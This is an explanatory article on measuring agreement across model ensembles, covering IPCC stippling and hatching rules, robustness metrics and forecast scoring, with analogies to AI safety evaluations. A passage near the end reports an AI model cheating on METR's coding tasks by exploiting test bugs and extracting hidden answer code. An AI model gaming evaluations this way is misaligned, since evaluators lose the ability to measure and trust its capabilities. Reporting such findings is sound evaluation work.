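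2. Count the models with a significant change. If they make up less than 50% of the ensemble, colour the box by the multi-model mean, add no dots, and stop.
3. If at least 50% show a significant change, check the signs of those models only. If at least 80% of them agree, colour the box and add dots. Otherwise, leave it white.

White now marks only boxes where most models project a significant change but disagree on its direction. A coloured box without dots means that most models project no significant change, and a box with dots means that most project a significant change and agree on its direction.

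The 80% applies only to the models with a significant change, so a box can get dots with fewer models agreeing than people might expect. In an ensemble of 21, the box passes the first stage if 11 models show a significant change, and it gets dots if 9 of those 11 agree on the direction. The other two can show a significant change in the opposite direction, and the remaining ten can show no significant change. Under AR4's rule, 19 models had to agree on the direction, but each of their changes could be tiny.

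The paper describes its percentages as "of course a subjective choice". In the slides for a talk also called *Mapping Model Agreement on Future Climate Projections*, Tebaldi and colleagues (2012) call them arbitrary and suggest that people could choose them to suit the application. They also mention, but do not adopt, a more formal option, which is to set the thresholds so that models behaving like independent coin tosses would rarely pass.

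They did have a reason to avoid AR4's 66% and 90%. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%, so readers could mistake 90% agreement on a map for a 90% probability. The share of models that agree isn't a probability, because the models are those that research groups happened to build and run, not a random sample of possible models. Some share components, and all of them could have the same error. To judge confidence from a count of models, scientists also have to consider how well the models perform and how closely related they are.

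Tebaldi and colleagues then redrew the maps for December to February with 21 models. The temperature maps hardly changed. The rainfall map for around 2020 had been mostly white under AR4's rule, but the new map showed that most models projected no significant change in most places. By around 2090, more boxes had dots and more were white, because more of the models' changes had emerged from the noise. Even so, models projected significant changes in opposite directions in only a few places. Tebaldi and colleagues argued that the common belief that climate models contradict each other about rainfall came largely from how researchers had counted agreement.

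The new rule also passed the test with eight runs of one model, leaving no areas white. This is weaker evidence for the new rule than the same test was against the old one, because the new rule could hardly have failed. An area turns white only if at least half the runs show significant changes and those changes go in different directions, which is very unlikely when all the runs share the same underlying response.

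Tebaldi and colleagues also checked more directly whether the maps depend on luck. The rule uses one run from each model, and a different run might have given a different map. Few models had enough runs to test this properly, so the team used 14 models that had each produced one run under each of three emissions scenarios. For each scenario, they took the 20 years around the time when average warming across the models reached 1°C, and treated the three results as repeats of one experiment. The three maps were very similar, which suggests that an ensemble of about this size gives stable maps whichever run represents each model. However, AR4's rule also passed this check, so a reproducible map can still be misleading.

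A nonsignificant t-test shows only that a change is small compared with the noise, but Tebaldi and colleagues interpret the outcome "no significant change" as agreement that the change is small. Where rainfall varies a great deal, even a large change can fail the test. Up to half the models could also show a significant change in this category, and those models need not agree on its sign.

### AR5, and changes that cancel out

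The physical science volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment report (AR5, 2013–14) included a test for noise, but applied it to the mean of the models rather than to each model separately. The *Atlas* chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment report, which reviews the earlier rules, describes the procedure. Researchers measured internal variability from control runs, in which greenhouse gases stay at pre-industrial levels, so any variation is natural. They cut these runs into 20-year blocks, averaged each block and took the standard deviation of the averages. A box got dots if the multi-model mean change was greater than two standard deviations and at least 90% of the models agreed on the sign. It got hatching (diagonal lines) if the mean change was less than one standard deviation.

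Boxes between these categories had no mark and no stated meaning. A more serious problem was that the hatching didn't distinguish strong conflict between models from a lack of change. If five of ten models project 20% more rain in some place and the other five project 20% less, the mean change is zero, so the box gets hatching. A box where all ten models project almost no change gets the same hatching. AR5 had added a noise test but applied it to the average of the models, so strong conflict could still look like a lack of change.

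The same thing can happen in safety evaluations. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, switching from English to Chinese made GPT-4o-mini less safe and Gemini 2.5 Pro safer. Together, the two models gave 83 harmful answers in English and 79 in Chinese, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the language made almost no difference.

AR5's volume on impacts and adaptation used a different system, which put every result in exactly one of four categories: very strong agreement, strong agreement, divergent change, and little or no change. The categories depended on how many models showed a change larger than the baseline variability, how many agreed on the sign of the change, or both, and they included an agreement threshold of 66%. This system had a separate label for conflicting models, "divergent change", but readers of both volumes had to learn two sets of marks.

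Zappa and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to identify large changes of opposite sign that cancel in the mean. In *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the sixth assessment report, Lee, Marotzke and colleagues say the report based its separate treatment of conflicting signals on that proposal.

Before that report, the IPCC had gone back to counting signs. Its special reports on 1.5°C of global warming (2018) and on the oceans and frozen regions (2019) treated a projected change as robust if at least 66% of the models agreed on its sign, with no test for noise. This brought back the fault that Tebaldi and colleagues had demonstrated years earlier, and the threshold was so low that agreement among ten of fifteen models was enough. The 2018 report used cross-hatching to mark where models agreed, while the 2019 report used hatching or shading to mark where they disagreed.

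### The AR6 rules

In the sixth assessment report, AR6, the volume on physical science (2021) set out two approaches for projections. The simple approach counts signs. If at least 80% of the models agree on the sign of the change, the box keeps its plain colour, and otherwise it gets diagonal lines. The advanced approach, like the rule of Tebaldi and colleagues, starts by comparing each model's change with noise. The change has to be larger than a variability threshold:

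γ = √2 × 1.645 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of 20-year averages in that model's control run, after researchers have removed any slow drift. The formula includes √2 because a projected change is the difference between two averages. Each average has a variance of σ², and the variances of independent averages add, so the difference has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so if internal variability were the only cause of the change, it would stay between −γ and +γ about 90% of the time.

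Multiplying the two constants gives γ ≈ 2.33σ. If a model's 20-year rainfall averages have a standard deviation of 3%, its threshold is about 7%. For that model, a projected increase of 8% would count as larger than noise, but an increase of 6% would not.

Some ensembles lack suitable control runs. For these, researchers estimate the threshold from σ₁, the standard deviation of single years in a recent period:

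γ = √(2/20) × 1.645 × σ₁

This formula assumes that each year is independent of the one before, so that averaging 20 years divides the standard deviation by √20. If wet years tend to follow wet years, 20-year averages vary more than that, so the threshold is too low and some noise will be counted as change.

Researchers then apply two cuts, which sort each box into one of three categories:

| Category | Models whose change exceeds their own γ | Models that agree on the sign | Mark on the map |
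|---|---|---|---|
| Robust signal | At least 66% | At least 80% of all models | Plain colour |
| Conflicting signals | At least 66% | Fewer than 80% of all models | Crossed lines |
| No change or no robust signal | Fewer than 66% | Any share | Diagonal lines |

In the IPCC's AR6 figure *Future emergence of anthropogenic signal at regional scale*, at least 30 of the 45 models must exceed their threshold and at least 36 must agree on the sign of the change.

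Every box falls into exactly one of the categories. The IPCC also reversed which areas it marks. In AR4 and in AR5's physical science volume, dots covered the robust areas and partly hid the colours that people most needed to see. In AR6, lines cover the doubtful areas instead.

Unlike AR5's rule, AR6's advanced approach compares each model's projected change with that model's own variability. Lee and colleagues explain that simulated natural variability differs substantially between models. A 5% increase in rainfall might stand out in one model but be ordinary in another, so a single threshold based on the average would be wrong for both. AR6 also lowered the multiplier from 2 to 1.645 and the threshold for sign agreement from 90% to 80%. The second change moves some boxes from "conflicting" to "robust".

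The IPCC chose an 80% agreement threshold for several reasons. A 90% threshold would provide high confidence that a change is real, but the IPCC considered it too strict for regional assessments and for quantities such as rainfall. It rejected 66% to avoid communicating weak confidence. Many studies with regional climate models already used 80%, partly because their ensembles were small. The IPCC also says that this threshold helps reduce the effect of models that share components. One chapter had fewer than five models, too few for 80% to be sensible, so it tied its threshold to the number of models.

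These reasons are mostly about convenience and convention. None of them is evidence that projections with 80% agreement come true more often than those with 70%, and nobody can yet check that for projections of the end of the century. They can still be good reasons, since a threshold that almost no rainfall projection could pass would be useless to planners, and a familiar one makes studies easier to compare. But someone who copies the number into another field is adopting a compromise that suited rainfall maps.

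With its 66% cutoff for noise, the IPCC uses the share of models as a probability, which Tebaldi and colleagues had tried to avoid. The IPCC states that when at least 66% of the models exceed their thresholds, the signal "likely" emerges from internal variability, and it defines "likely" as a probability above 66%.

AR6 also applies the 80% threshold to all the models, including those with no significant change, whereas Tebaldi and colleagues count only the models with significant change. Suppose that 30 of 45 models project a significant increase in rainfall, and the other 15 project changes close to zero, 5 slightly positive and 10 slightly negative. The 30 models are enough for the box to pass the noise test, but only 35 models project any increase, one short of the 36 required. AR6's rule therefore labels the box "conflicting signals", although no model projects a significant decrease.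 Under the rule of Tebaldi and colleagues, all 30 of the models counted would agree, and the box would get dots. Such an uneven split among the 15 would be uncommon, but it shows that "80% agreement" is ambiguous without a statement of which models are counted.

### One map point under two rules

This example uses an invented grid box and ten invented models, each with one run. The table gives each model's projected change in rainfall, the standard deviation σ of its 20-year averages, and the resulting threshold γ, all as percentages of average rainfall.

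| Model | Change | σ | γ | Larger than γ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | No |
| B | +2.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | Yes |
| C | +1.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | No |
| D | +3.9 | 1.8 | 4.2 | No |
| E | −0.6 | 1.4 | 3.3 | No |
| F | +1.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 | No |
| G | +4.0 | 1.6 | 3.7 | Yes |
| H | +2.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | No |
| I | +0.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | No |
| J | +3.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | No |

Under AR4's rule, agreement depends only on the sign of each model's projected change. Nine of the ten models project an increase, which meets the 90% threshold, so the box gets a colour for the mean change of +2.1% and the dots that mark the strongest agreement.

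The first step in AR6's advanced approach is to count the changes that exceed γ. Only models B and G pass, which is 20% of the ensemble and far below the required 66%. The box is therefore classified as "no change or no robust signal" and marked with diagonal lines, and the agreement on the sign doesn't affect this result. Models B and H show why each model needs its own threshold, since both project +2.8% but only B's change is larger than its noise.

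AR4's dots make some sense here. If there were no real change and the models were independent, nine or more of the ten would share a sign only about 2% of the time. Perhaps all the models respond to greenhouse gases with an increase too small to distinguish from the noise in a single run. Averaging several runs of each model would help settle this, because it would shrink the noise and leave the response. Until then, AR6's full label, "no change or no robust signal", is accurate, but anyone who shortened it to "no change" would be claiming more than the ten runs support.

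The box would also get different marks within AR6. Nine models out of ten is more than 80%, so under the simple approach it has high agreement and no lines. Readers of the report can see both approaches, because its chapter on global projections uses the advanced one for maps of average rainfall change while its chapter on the water cycle uses the simple one. The IPCC justifies this by purpose, using the simple approach to show whether models agree on a direction and the advanced approach to show whether the change stands out from natural variation. A 2% increase that is hard to distinguish from ordinary wet and dry decades may not matter to an engineer who sizes storm drains, but a scientist who studies how rainfall responds to warming might care about it a good deal.

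### From single points to regions

Each of these verdicts applies to a single box, and a change can fail in every box of a region yet be robust for the region as a whole. Chance variation differs from place to place, so when researchers average the boxes, a wet decade in one partly offsets a dry decade in another, while a change that all the boxes share remains.

The size of the benefit depends on how closely the boxes vary together. If each of n boxes has a standard deviation of σ, and each pair has a correlation of ρ (0 if they vary independently, 1 if they move in step), the standard deviation of the regional average is:

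σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

Suppose a model projects a 2% increase in each of 25 boxes, and the threshold γ is 4% in each, so no box passes. If the boxes vary independently, the threshold for the regional average is a fifth as large, 0.8%, and the same 2% increase passes. With a correlation of 0.3 between boxes, the regional threshold is about 2.3% and the increase still fails. Neighbouring places often have the same wet and dry spells, so 25 boxes provide much less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

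The IPCC illustrates the effect with a large set of runs from one model, CanESM2. Researchers asked how much the world would have to warm before a day of rain so heavy that it occurs once in 20 years became significantly more likely. The increase emerged at a lower level of warming when they averaged over 25 boxes than in a single box. Observations show a similar effect. Only about 10% of weather stations have a significant trend in the heaviest day of rain each year, yet the IPCC judges it likely that such rain has intensified over the world's land as a whole.

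The IPCC's *Analysing robustness and uncertainty in climate change signals across spatial scales*, another AR6 figure, shows the same contrast in projections of the heaviest five-day rainfall in South Asia for 2081–2100. The changes are robust for the region but not in individual grid boxes, where local variability is large. Averaging over an area reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove disagreement between models. For wind speed over Central Africa in 2041–2060, individual models project changes of opposite sign even in the regional averages.

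A rule that works box by box therefore tends to miss real changes, which statisticians call a Type II error (a Type I error is finding a change where there is none). Using larger areas isn't always the remedy, because a regional average can hide an increase in the north and a decrease in the south, and people who build flood defences need to know about their own valley. The IPCC considers both scales relevant because adaptation happens locally and nationally.

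In a safety benchmark, a single request is loosely like a box, and the overall harmful-response rate is loosely like a region. So flips like those in Larsen's experiment don't prove that the overall rate is unreliable.

### The case against a universal rule

McSweeney and Jones (2013), in *No consensus on consensus*, doubted that any single method could serve everyone who uses climate projections. One of their reasons is that the size of the area strongly affects whether researchers can detect a change. A claim about significance is therefore incomplete without a scale. They showed that smoothing the projections over larger areas gives more information about changes that are hard to detect at single points.

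They also argue that a map would ideally show how large a change is, whether the models agree on it and whether it exceeds the noise, but that showing all three at once makes the map hard to read. A map that suits a climate scientist may be useless to a city planner, which is a reason to make different maps for different audiences. AR6's two approaches partly meet that need. The IPCC acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all method" for representing robustness in these ensembles.

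Another objection is that nearly all of these rules concern a change in the average. McSweeney and Jones point out that rainfall can become more variable while its average stays the same. A place that gets more droughts and more floods might show no significant change on any of these maps, even though its farmers would notice the difference. Lee and colleagues repeat this warning in AR6 and add that even changes smaller than internal variability can have effects if they persist for decades.

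McSweeney and Jones also compared the message that readers got from AR4 with the message from newer projections. In some regions, the reported agreement among the models had changed, mostly because of new methods of measuring it. The two generations of climate models showed no discernible differences that would explain the change. A reader who compared the two sets of maps could easily have mistaken what was mainly a change in method for a change in the science. To find out whether the models have come to agree more, researchers need to apply the same rule to both generations.

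## How are spread and sign agreement measured, and what does each miss?

Each measure of agreement captures some features of the results and ignores others, so switching measures can look like a change in the evidence. In a hypothetical example, a developer applies a safety intervention, such as extra refusal training, to ten variants of a language model. An evaluator measures each variant's harmful-response rate before and after the intervention and subtracts the first rate from the second, so a negative number is an improvement.

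| Variant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | −6 | −5 | −5 | −4 | −4 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | +4 |

Each measured rate has a standard error of 0.7 points, meaning that it typically differs by about that much from the true rate, which is the rate that an unlimited number of answers would give. About 970 answers give this standard error when the true rate is 5%. A change is the difference between two measured rates, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is √2 × 0.7, or about 1 point.

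Variant 10 got worse by about four standard errors, which chance alone would hardly ever produce. Variant 9 improved by only half a standard error. If the intervention had no effect on a variant, the evaluator would see an improvement at least that large about 31% of the time.

### Mean, standard deviation and range

The usual summary figures look quite different with and without variant 10:

| Measure | All ten variants | Without variant 10 |
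|---|---|---|
| Mean change | −2.85 | −3.61 |
| Median change | −3.5 | −4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.89 | 1.69 |
| Range, highest minus lowest | 10 | 5.5 |
| Size of mean divided by standard deviation | 0.99 | 2.13 |
| Sign agreement | 90% | 100% |

On average, the intervention cut harmful answers by almost three points, but the mean doesn't show that one variant got worse. The median shows even less, since it would still be −3.5 if variant 10 had risen by 40 points instead of 4.

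The mean also gives every variant the same weight. Suppose that half of all users talk to variant 10 and the rest are split equally among the other nine variants. The average user would face a harmful-response rate 0.2 points higher than before, even though the mean over variants fell by 2.85 points. A change in percentage points also leaves out the starting rate. A drop of 6 points could take a variant from 7% to 1% or from 40% to 34%, and a variant that already rarely gave harmful answers has little room to improve.

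The formula for the standard deviation is:

s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

Here xᵢ is the change in one variant, x̄ is the mean change and n is the number of variants. Because the formula squares each variant's distance from the mean, variant 10 alone accounts for 63% of the sum. A reader can tell from a standard deviation of 2.89 that the variants responded differently, but not that most of the difference comes from one variant, or whether that variant did unusually well or badly.

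Some of this spread is measurement noise. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 8.34, and noise with a standard error of about 1 point should add 0.98 to it. Subtracting that leaves 7.36, so the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 2.7 points. The evaluator needs the standard errors to work this out. If each rate had a standard error of 2 points, noise alone would give the changes a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the same ten numbers would be weak evidence that the variants differ.

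The range depends only on the two most extreme variants, and its width alone doesn't show whether any variant got worse. A range of 10 points could mean changes from −12 to −2, which are all improvements, or from −6 to +4, where at least one variant got worse. The range also tends to grow with the number of variants. For normally distributed results, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations with five variants, 3.1 with ten and 3.7 with twenty, so ranges from small and large tests aren't directly comparable.

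### The ratio of signal to noise

A mean change of 3 points is more convincing when the variants lie close together. Tebaldi and colleagues mention simple criteria that climate researchers use to show agreement, including a ratio based on the spread across models, measured as one or two standard deviations. Written so that larger values are better, this is a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average change divided by a measure of variation. For the ten variants it is 2.85 / 2.89, or about 1.

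The name is ambiguous because "noise" can refer to different things:

| What the mean change is divided by | Ratio | What the ratio helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across variants, 2.89 | 1.0 | Whether another variant would probably improve |
| Standard error of one variant's change, 0.99 | 2.9 | Whether a typical change would stand out in a single test |
| Standard error of the mean, 2.89 / √10 = 0.91 | 3.1 | Whether the average effect differs from zero |

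One evaluator could report a ratio of 1 and another a ratio of 3 from identical results. The bottom row is the easiest to misread, because its ratio grows as the evaluator adds variants. If forty variants repeated the same pattern, the ratio would exceed 6, which would be overwhelming evidence of an average improvement even though four of the variants had got worse.

If the divisor is the standard deviation and the changes followed a normal distribution, a ratio of 1 would mean that about 84% of the variants fell below zero, and a ratio of 2 would mean that about 98% did. But a ratio near zero can mean either that all the variants barely changed or that they changed a lot in opposite directions. AR5's hatching also failed to separate these two cases.

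### Counting signs, and what chance produces

Sign agreement is the share of variants that changed in the most common direction. Nine of the ten variants improved, so agreement is 90%. Like Larsen's stability index, it measures the size of the majority but not what the minority did. Agreement would still be 90% if variant 10 had risen by 40 points, or if each of the other nine had fallen by only a tenth of a point.

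Even this count depends on how the evaluator treats small changes. *How to interpret agreement on sign of change*, a guide from Sweden's weather service (SMHI), classes each model as showing a decrease, no change or an increase, and treats the direction with the most models as dominant. If the evaluator counts anything within one standard error of zero as no change, variant 9 moves out of the majority and agreement falls from 90% to 80%.

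Exact ties cause a similar problem. A well-trained model may give no harmful answers before or after the intervention, so its change is zero. By default, the climate-analysis software xclim counts increases, decreases and zeros separately and reports the largest share, but users can choose to count each zero as both an increase and a decrease. If five variants improved and five did not change, agreement would be 50% under the default and 100% under the alternative.

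Chance alone can produce high agreement in a small ensemble. Suppose that an intervention does nothing, so each variant is equally likely to show a rise or a fall, like a fair coin. The probability that at least m of n independent variants share a sign is:

P = 2 × [C(n, m) + C(n, m + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variants out of n. The sum is doubled because the variants could agree on either a rise or a fall. The formula holds when m is more than half of n. For ten variants and 80% agreement, m is 8, so the sum is 45 + 10 + 1 = 56. P is then 112 / 1,024, or 10.9%.

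| Variants | Needed for 80% agreement | Chance of agreement in either direction | Chance of agreement on an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 16 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The 80% threshold in AR6's rule is therefore a weak test with five variants and a strict one with twenty. Evaluators can use the last column only if they predicted an improvement before seeing the results.

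Testing many outcomes makes accidental agreement more likely. If the evaluator sorts the requests into twenty kinds of harm and the intervention affects none of them, about two will show 80% agreement among ten variants by chance. The calculation also treats the variants as independent, but variants of one parent model tend to respond alike, which makes accidental agreement more common than the table shows.

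Nine out of ten is a rough estimate of the true share of improving variants, even if the variants are independent. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

It might seem that an evaluator who reported all these measures together would be safe. The following ten changes are a mirror image of the original ones, each reflected to the other side of the mean:

| Variant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
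|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected change | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −3.7 | −5.2 | −9.7 |

The mean is again −2.85, the standard deviation 2.89, the width of the range 10, the ratio about 1 and the sign agreement 90%. Only the median differs. It is −2.2 instead of −3.5, which makes the reflected set look worse. But only one variant appears to get worse, by 0.3 points, well within its measurement error, and the outlier is a large improvement. Someone deciding whether to release all ten variants would much prefer this set, but would have to look at the worst single change to see why.

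### Comparing whole distributions

In 2013, the climate scientists Knutti and Sedláček proposed a measure of robustness, R, that combines in one number the size of the change, its sign, natural variability and the spread between models (Lorenz, Merrifield and colleagues, 2021, *Robustness and uncertainties in temperature and precipitation over CMIP generations*).

R compares cumulative distribution functions. Such a function, F(x), gives the share of results at or below each value x, so its curve climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases. Following the definition in xclim's documentation, R is:

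R = 1 − A₁ / A₂

A₁ = ∫ [F_models(x) − F_mean(x)]² dx

A₂ = ∫ [F_mean(x) − F_past(x)]² dx

F_models describes the projections of the individual models, F_mean the projection of the multi-model mean, and F_past the historical climate. A₁ is large when the models differ from their mean, and A₂ is large when the mean differs from the past. If the models agree perfectly, A₁ is zero and R is 1, but R has no lower limit. In an illustration with five models, Lorenz and colleagues get an R of 0.874.

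A simplified version of R can be calculated for the ten variants. F_models rises by 0.1 at each variant's change, F_mean jumps from 0 to 1 at −2.85, and F_past does the same at zero (no change). F_mean and F_past differ by 1 between −2.85 and zero, so A₂ is 2.85. The squared gaps between F_models and F_mean add up to an A₁ of 0.605, so R = 1 − 0.605 / 2.85 ≈ 0.79. This version ignores measurement noise, which widens the curves in the original, so the result isn't comparable with values from climate research.

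Variant 10 has little influence on A₁. Between zero and +4, the curves differ by 0.1 because one variant in ten lies further up. The squared difference is 0.01, so this interval adds only 0.04 to A₁. The variant has a larger effect through the mean, which it pulls towards zero. Without this variant, R would be 0.88. Reflecting every result about the mean leaves both areas unchanged, so the reflected set has the same R as the original.

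Lorenz and colleagues interpret an R near zero as a model spread comparable to the signal, and a negative R as a spread much larger than the signal. For the ten variants, the standard deviation almost equals the mean change, yet the simplified R is 0.79, so "comparable" can't mean that the two are equal. An evaluator who borrowed a threshold for R would have to work out again how much spread it permits.

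R can also be low when all the variants barely change. If five variants improve by 0.5 points and five get worse by 0.3, the mean change is −0.1 and the simplified R is −1, although no variant moved by more than half a point. To address this, Lorenz and colleagues show R alongside the share of models with a significant change, and their key has a separate label for an "inconsistent model response".

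### Checking spread against what happens

All the measures so far only compare results with one another. Ten variants can give similar results that are all misleading about an eleventh. Weather forecasters can check an ensemble for this problem by waiting a few days and observing the weather.

One check is whether an ensemble's spread predicts its error. The forecaster groups past forecasts by the spread of their members and calculates the typical error of the ensemble mean in each group. If spread is a good guide to uncertainty, the groups with more spread should have larger errors, and for a large ensemble the typical error should roughly equal the spread. An ensemble whose members differ by 1°C but whose mean is usually wrong by 3°C is overconfident.

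Another check is the rank histogram. For each forecast, the forecaster sorts the members from lowest to highest and records where the observation falls among them. With ten members, there are eleven possible positions, including below the lowest and above the highest. If the observation is like another draw from the members' distribution, each position is equally likely, and the histogram is flat over many forecasts. A U shape means the spread is too small, so observations fall outside the ensemble too often. A hump in the middle means the spread is too large, and a slope points to a consistent bias.

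A forecast can have a flat histogram without being useful. A forecaster who ignored today's weather and always used the temperatures from past years on the same date would get a flat histogram if the climate were stable. The spread would match the actual variation in temperature, but it would be so wide that the forecast added nothing to the historical record.

The equivalent for a safety evaluation would be to predict the effect on a new variant and then test that prediction. If the new variant is another random draw from the same population as the original ten, it has a 1 in 11 chance of doing worse than all ten. Many such tests would show whether the new variants came from the same population. Leaving out each original variant in turn can't replace these tests, because the best and the worst always fall outside the range of the other nine.

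The check also needs a reliable observation. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR notes that forecasters usually ignore errors in their observations, which is reasonable if those errors are much smaller than the expected errors in the forecast. Zhang's results suggest that safety evaluators often can't ignore measurement error, because rewording the judge's instructions changed one model's rate by 24 points.

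Climate projections for the late twenty-first century can't yet be compared with what happens. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues warn that multi-model ensembles contain few models, that it is unclear how those models sample the possible ones, and that extreme behaviour is often missing. The spread of such an ensemble can therefore be too small without anyone finding out in time.

### Forecast hubs

Epidemiologists have tested ensembles against outcomes on a large scale. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in April 2020, and each week it combined the latest forecasts into an ensemble. It held over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

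These forecasts come as intervals, for example a range that should contain the true number of deaths 80% of the time. A common way to grade one is the interval score, for which lower is better. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

An interval's score adds a penalty for its width to a penalty for outcomes that fall outside it. The weighted interval score combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the median forecast. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes it as a test of both calibration (whether 80% intervals contain about 80% of the outcomes) and sharpness (how informative the intervals are).

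The table of ten variants can supply a forecast of this kind. Assuming a normal distribution, an 80% interval for the change in an eleventh variant runs from −7.0 to +1.3. An evaluator who dismissed variant 10 as a fluke would calculate a narrower interval, from −6.1 to −1.1. Since α is 0.2, every point by which the outcome misses an interval adds 10 to the score:

| Change in the eleventh variant | Score with all ten variants | Score without variant 10 |
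|---|---|---|
| −4 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| +4 | 35.0 | 56.2 |

If nine in ten new variants changed by −4 and one in ten by +4, the narrow forecast would have the better average score, 10.1 against 11.0. An 80% interval can miss a fifth of the outcomes, so the score gives the evaluator little reason to include a rare bad one. Scoring a wider interval, such as a 95% one, penalizes leaving it out more, which is a good reason to score several intervals together.

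In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored the hub's forecasts of deaths during the first year and a half of the pandemic. Accuracy varied widely between single models, and over time for the same model. The ensemble was more consistent and did better than every model that contributed to it. Its error, measured by the weighted interval score, was 39% lower than a simple baseline's. Eighteen of the single models also beat that baseline.

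This is evidence for combining models, and nobody has comparable evidence for rainfall in 2090. But it doesn't show that close agreement between models is a sign of accuracy. The hub's measure was also an average over many weeks and places, so a forecast could score well overall and still fail badly at particular times.

Influenza forecasts show such failures. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports how often the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of hospital admissions:

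| Season | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| 2022–23 | 85.7% | 77.9% |

The intervals were too narrow in both seasons, and almost all the individual models were overconfident too. Coverage fell further when admissions changed rapidly. Between October 2022 and January 2023, while admissions rose and then peaked, only one model's 95% intervals contained more than 80% of the outcomes. COVID-19 forecasts were similarly too low while the numbers were rising and too high while they were falling. When models err in the same direction, combining them doesn't cancel the errors, and forecasters can't detect the errors from agreement between the models.

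Fair scoring also requires comparable tests. Weighted interval scores, where lower is better, tend to be lower when there are few cases, so a model that submitted forecasts only in quiet weeks would look better than it was. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* corrects for this by comparing each pair of ensembles only on the dates that both covered. Safety evaluators face the same problem when they compare models tested on different sets of requests.

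Signal and noise can also be measured when results aren't simple averages. Bröcker and Bach (2025) define a signal-to-noise ratio for any forecast that can be scored, including a stated probability for a yes-or-no event. Whether a model will give a harmful answer to a particular request is such an event, so the ratio could apply to safety tests in which someone predicts the answers first.

### Running every defensible analysis

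Results can also vary with who analyses them. Two analysts with the same transcripts may use different judges, exclude different answers or count successes differently. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every combination and report all the results. Three judges, four sets of judge instructions, two ways to treat cut-off answers and two definitions of success would give 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions of one harmful-response rate. Zhang's twelve sets of instructions are a small multiverse that varies only one step.

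The results show which choices matter. If the rate stays under 2% in all 48 versions, a critic who disputes the result has to find an option outside the list. If it exceeds 2% only with one particular judge, critics can focus on whether that judge is accurate.

As with climate models, the share of versions that agree isn't a probability. An analyst who added ten nearly identical judge prompts, all lenient, would raise the share of low rates without learning anything. The list of versions also depends on someone's opinion of which are defensible. A list that is too short hides uncertainty, and one that includes bad methods can make a sound result look fragile.

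In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, described its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half of the time.

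METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, it means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon with three different treatments of these attempts:

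| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, even though all the estimates come from the same model and the same answers. The standard method's interval excludes both of the other estimates. It covers uncertainty within that method but not uncertainty about which method to use. Averaging the estimates wouldn't help, because the mean of about 117 hours or more doesn't correspond to any method of analysis that anyone would defend.

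Each treatment answers a somewhat different question, which *When AI Analysts Disagree* warned can happen with defensible ways of measuring. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model can get a scoring program to accept. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks. That loss is why the interval is so wide.

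The choice also affects comparisons between models. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both if their scores stayed the same.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR also believes that the prompts in the test software and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a fuller multiverse analysis would have to vary those too.

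## How much does agreement count when the models are related?

If ten variants of one language model all improve, that may be weaker evidence than the same agreement among ten unrelated models. The variants share most of their weights, so they may agree because of something they have in common and not because the result is true. The same applies to climate models, which share equations, data and code. The coin-toss probabilities for sign agreement still treat each variant as a separate piece of evidence, and the IPCC's rules count every climate model equally.

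### Independent lies

The usual argument for trusting agreement goes back to the population biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". By lies he meant the simplifications that every workable model of nature contains and that its maker knows to be false. Any single result might come from one of these simplifications, but that explanation becomes less likely if several models simplify in different ways and still give the same result.

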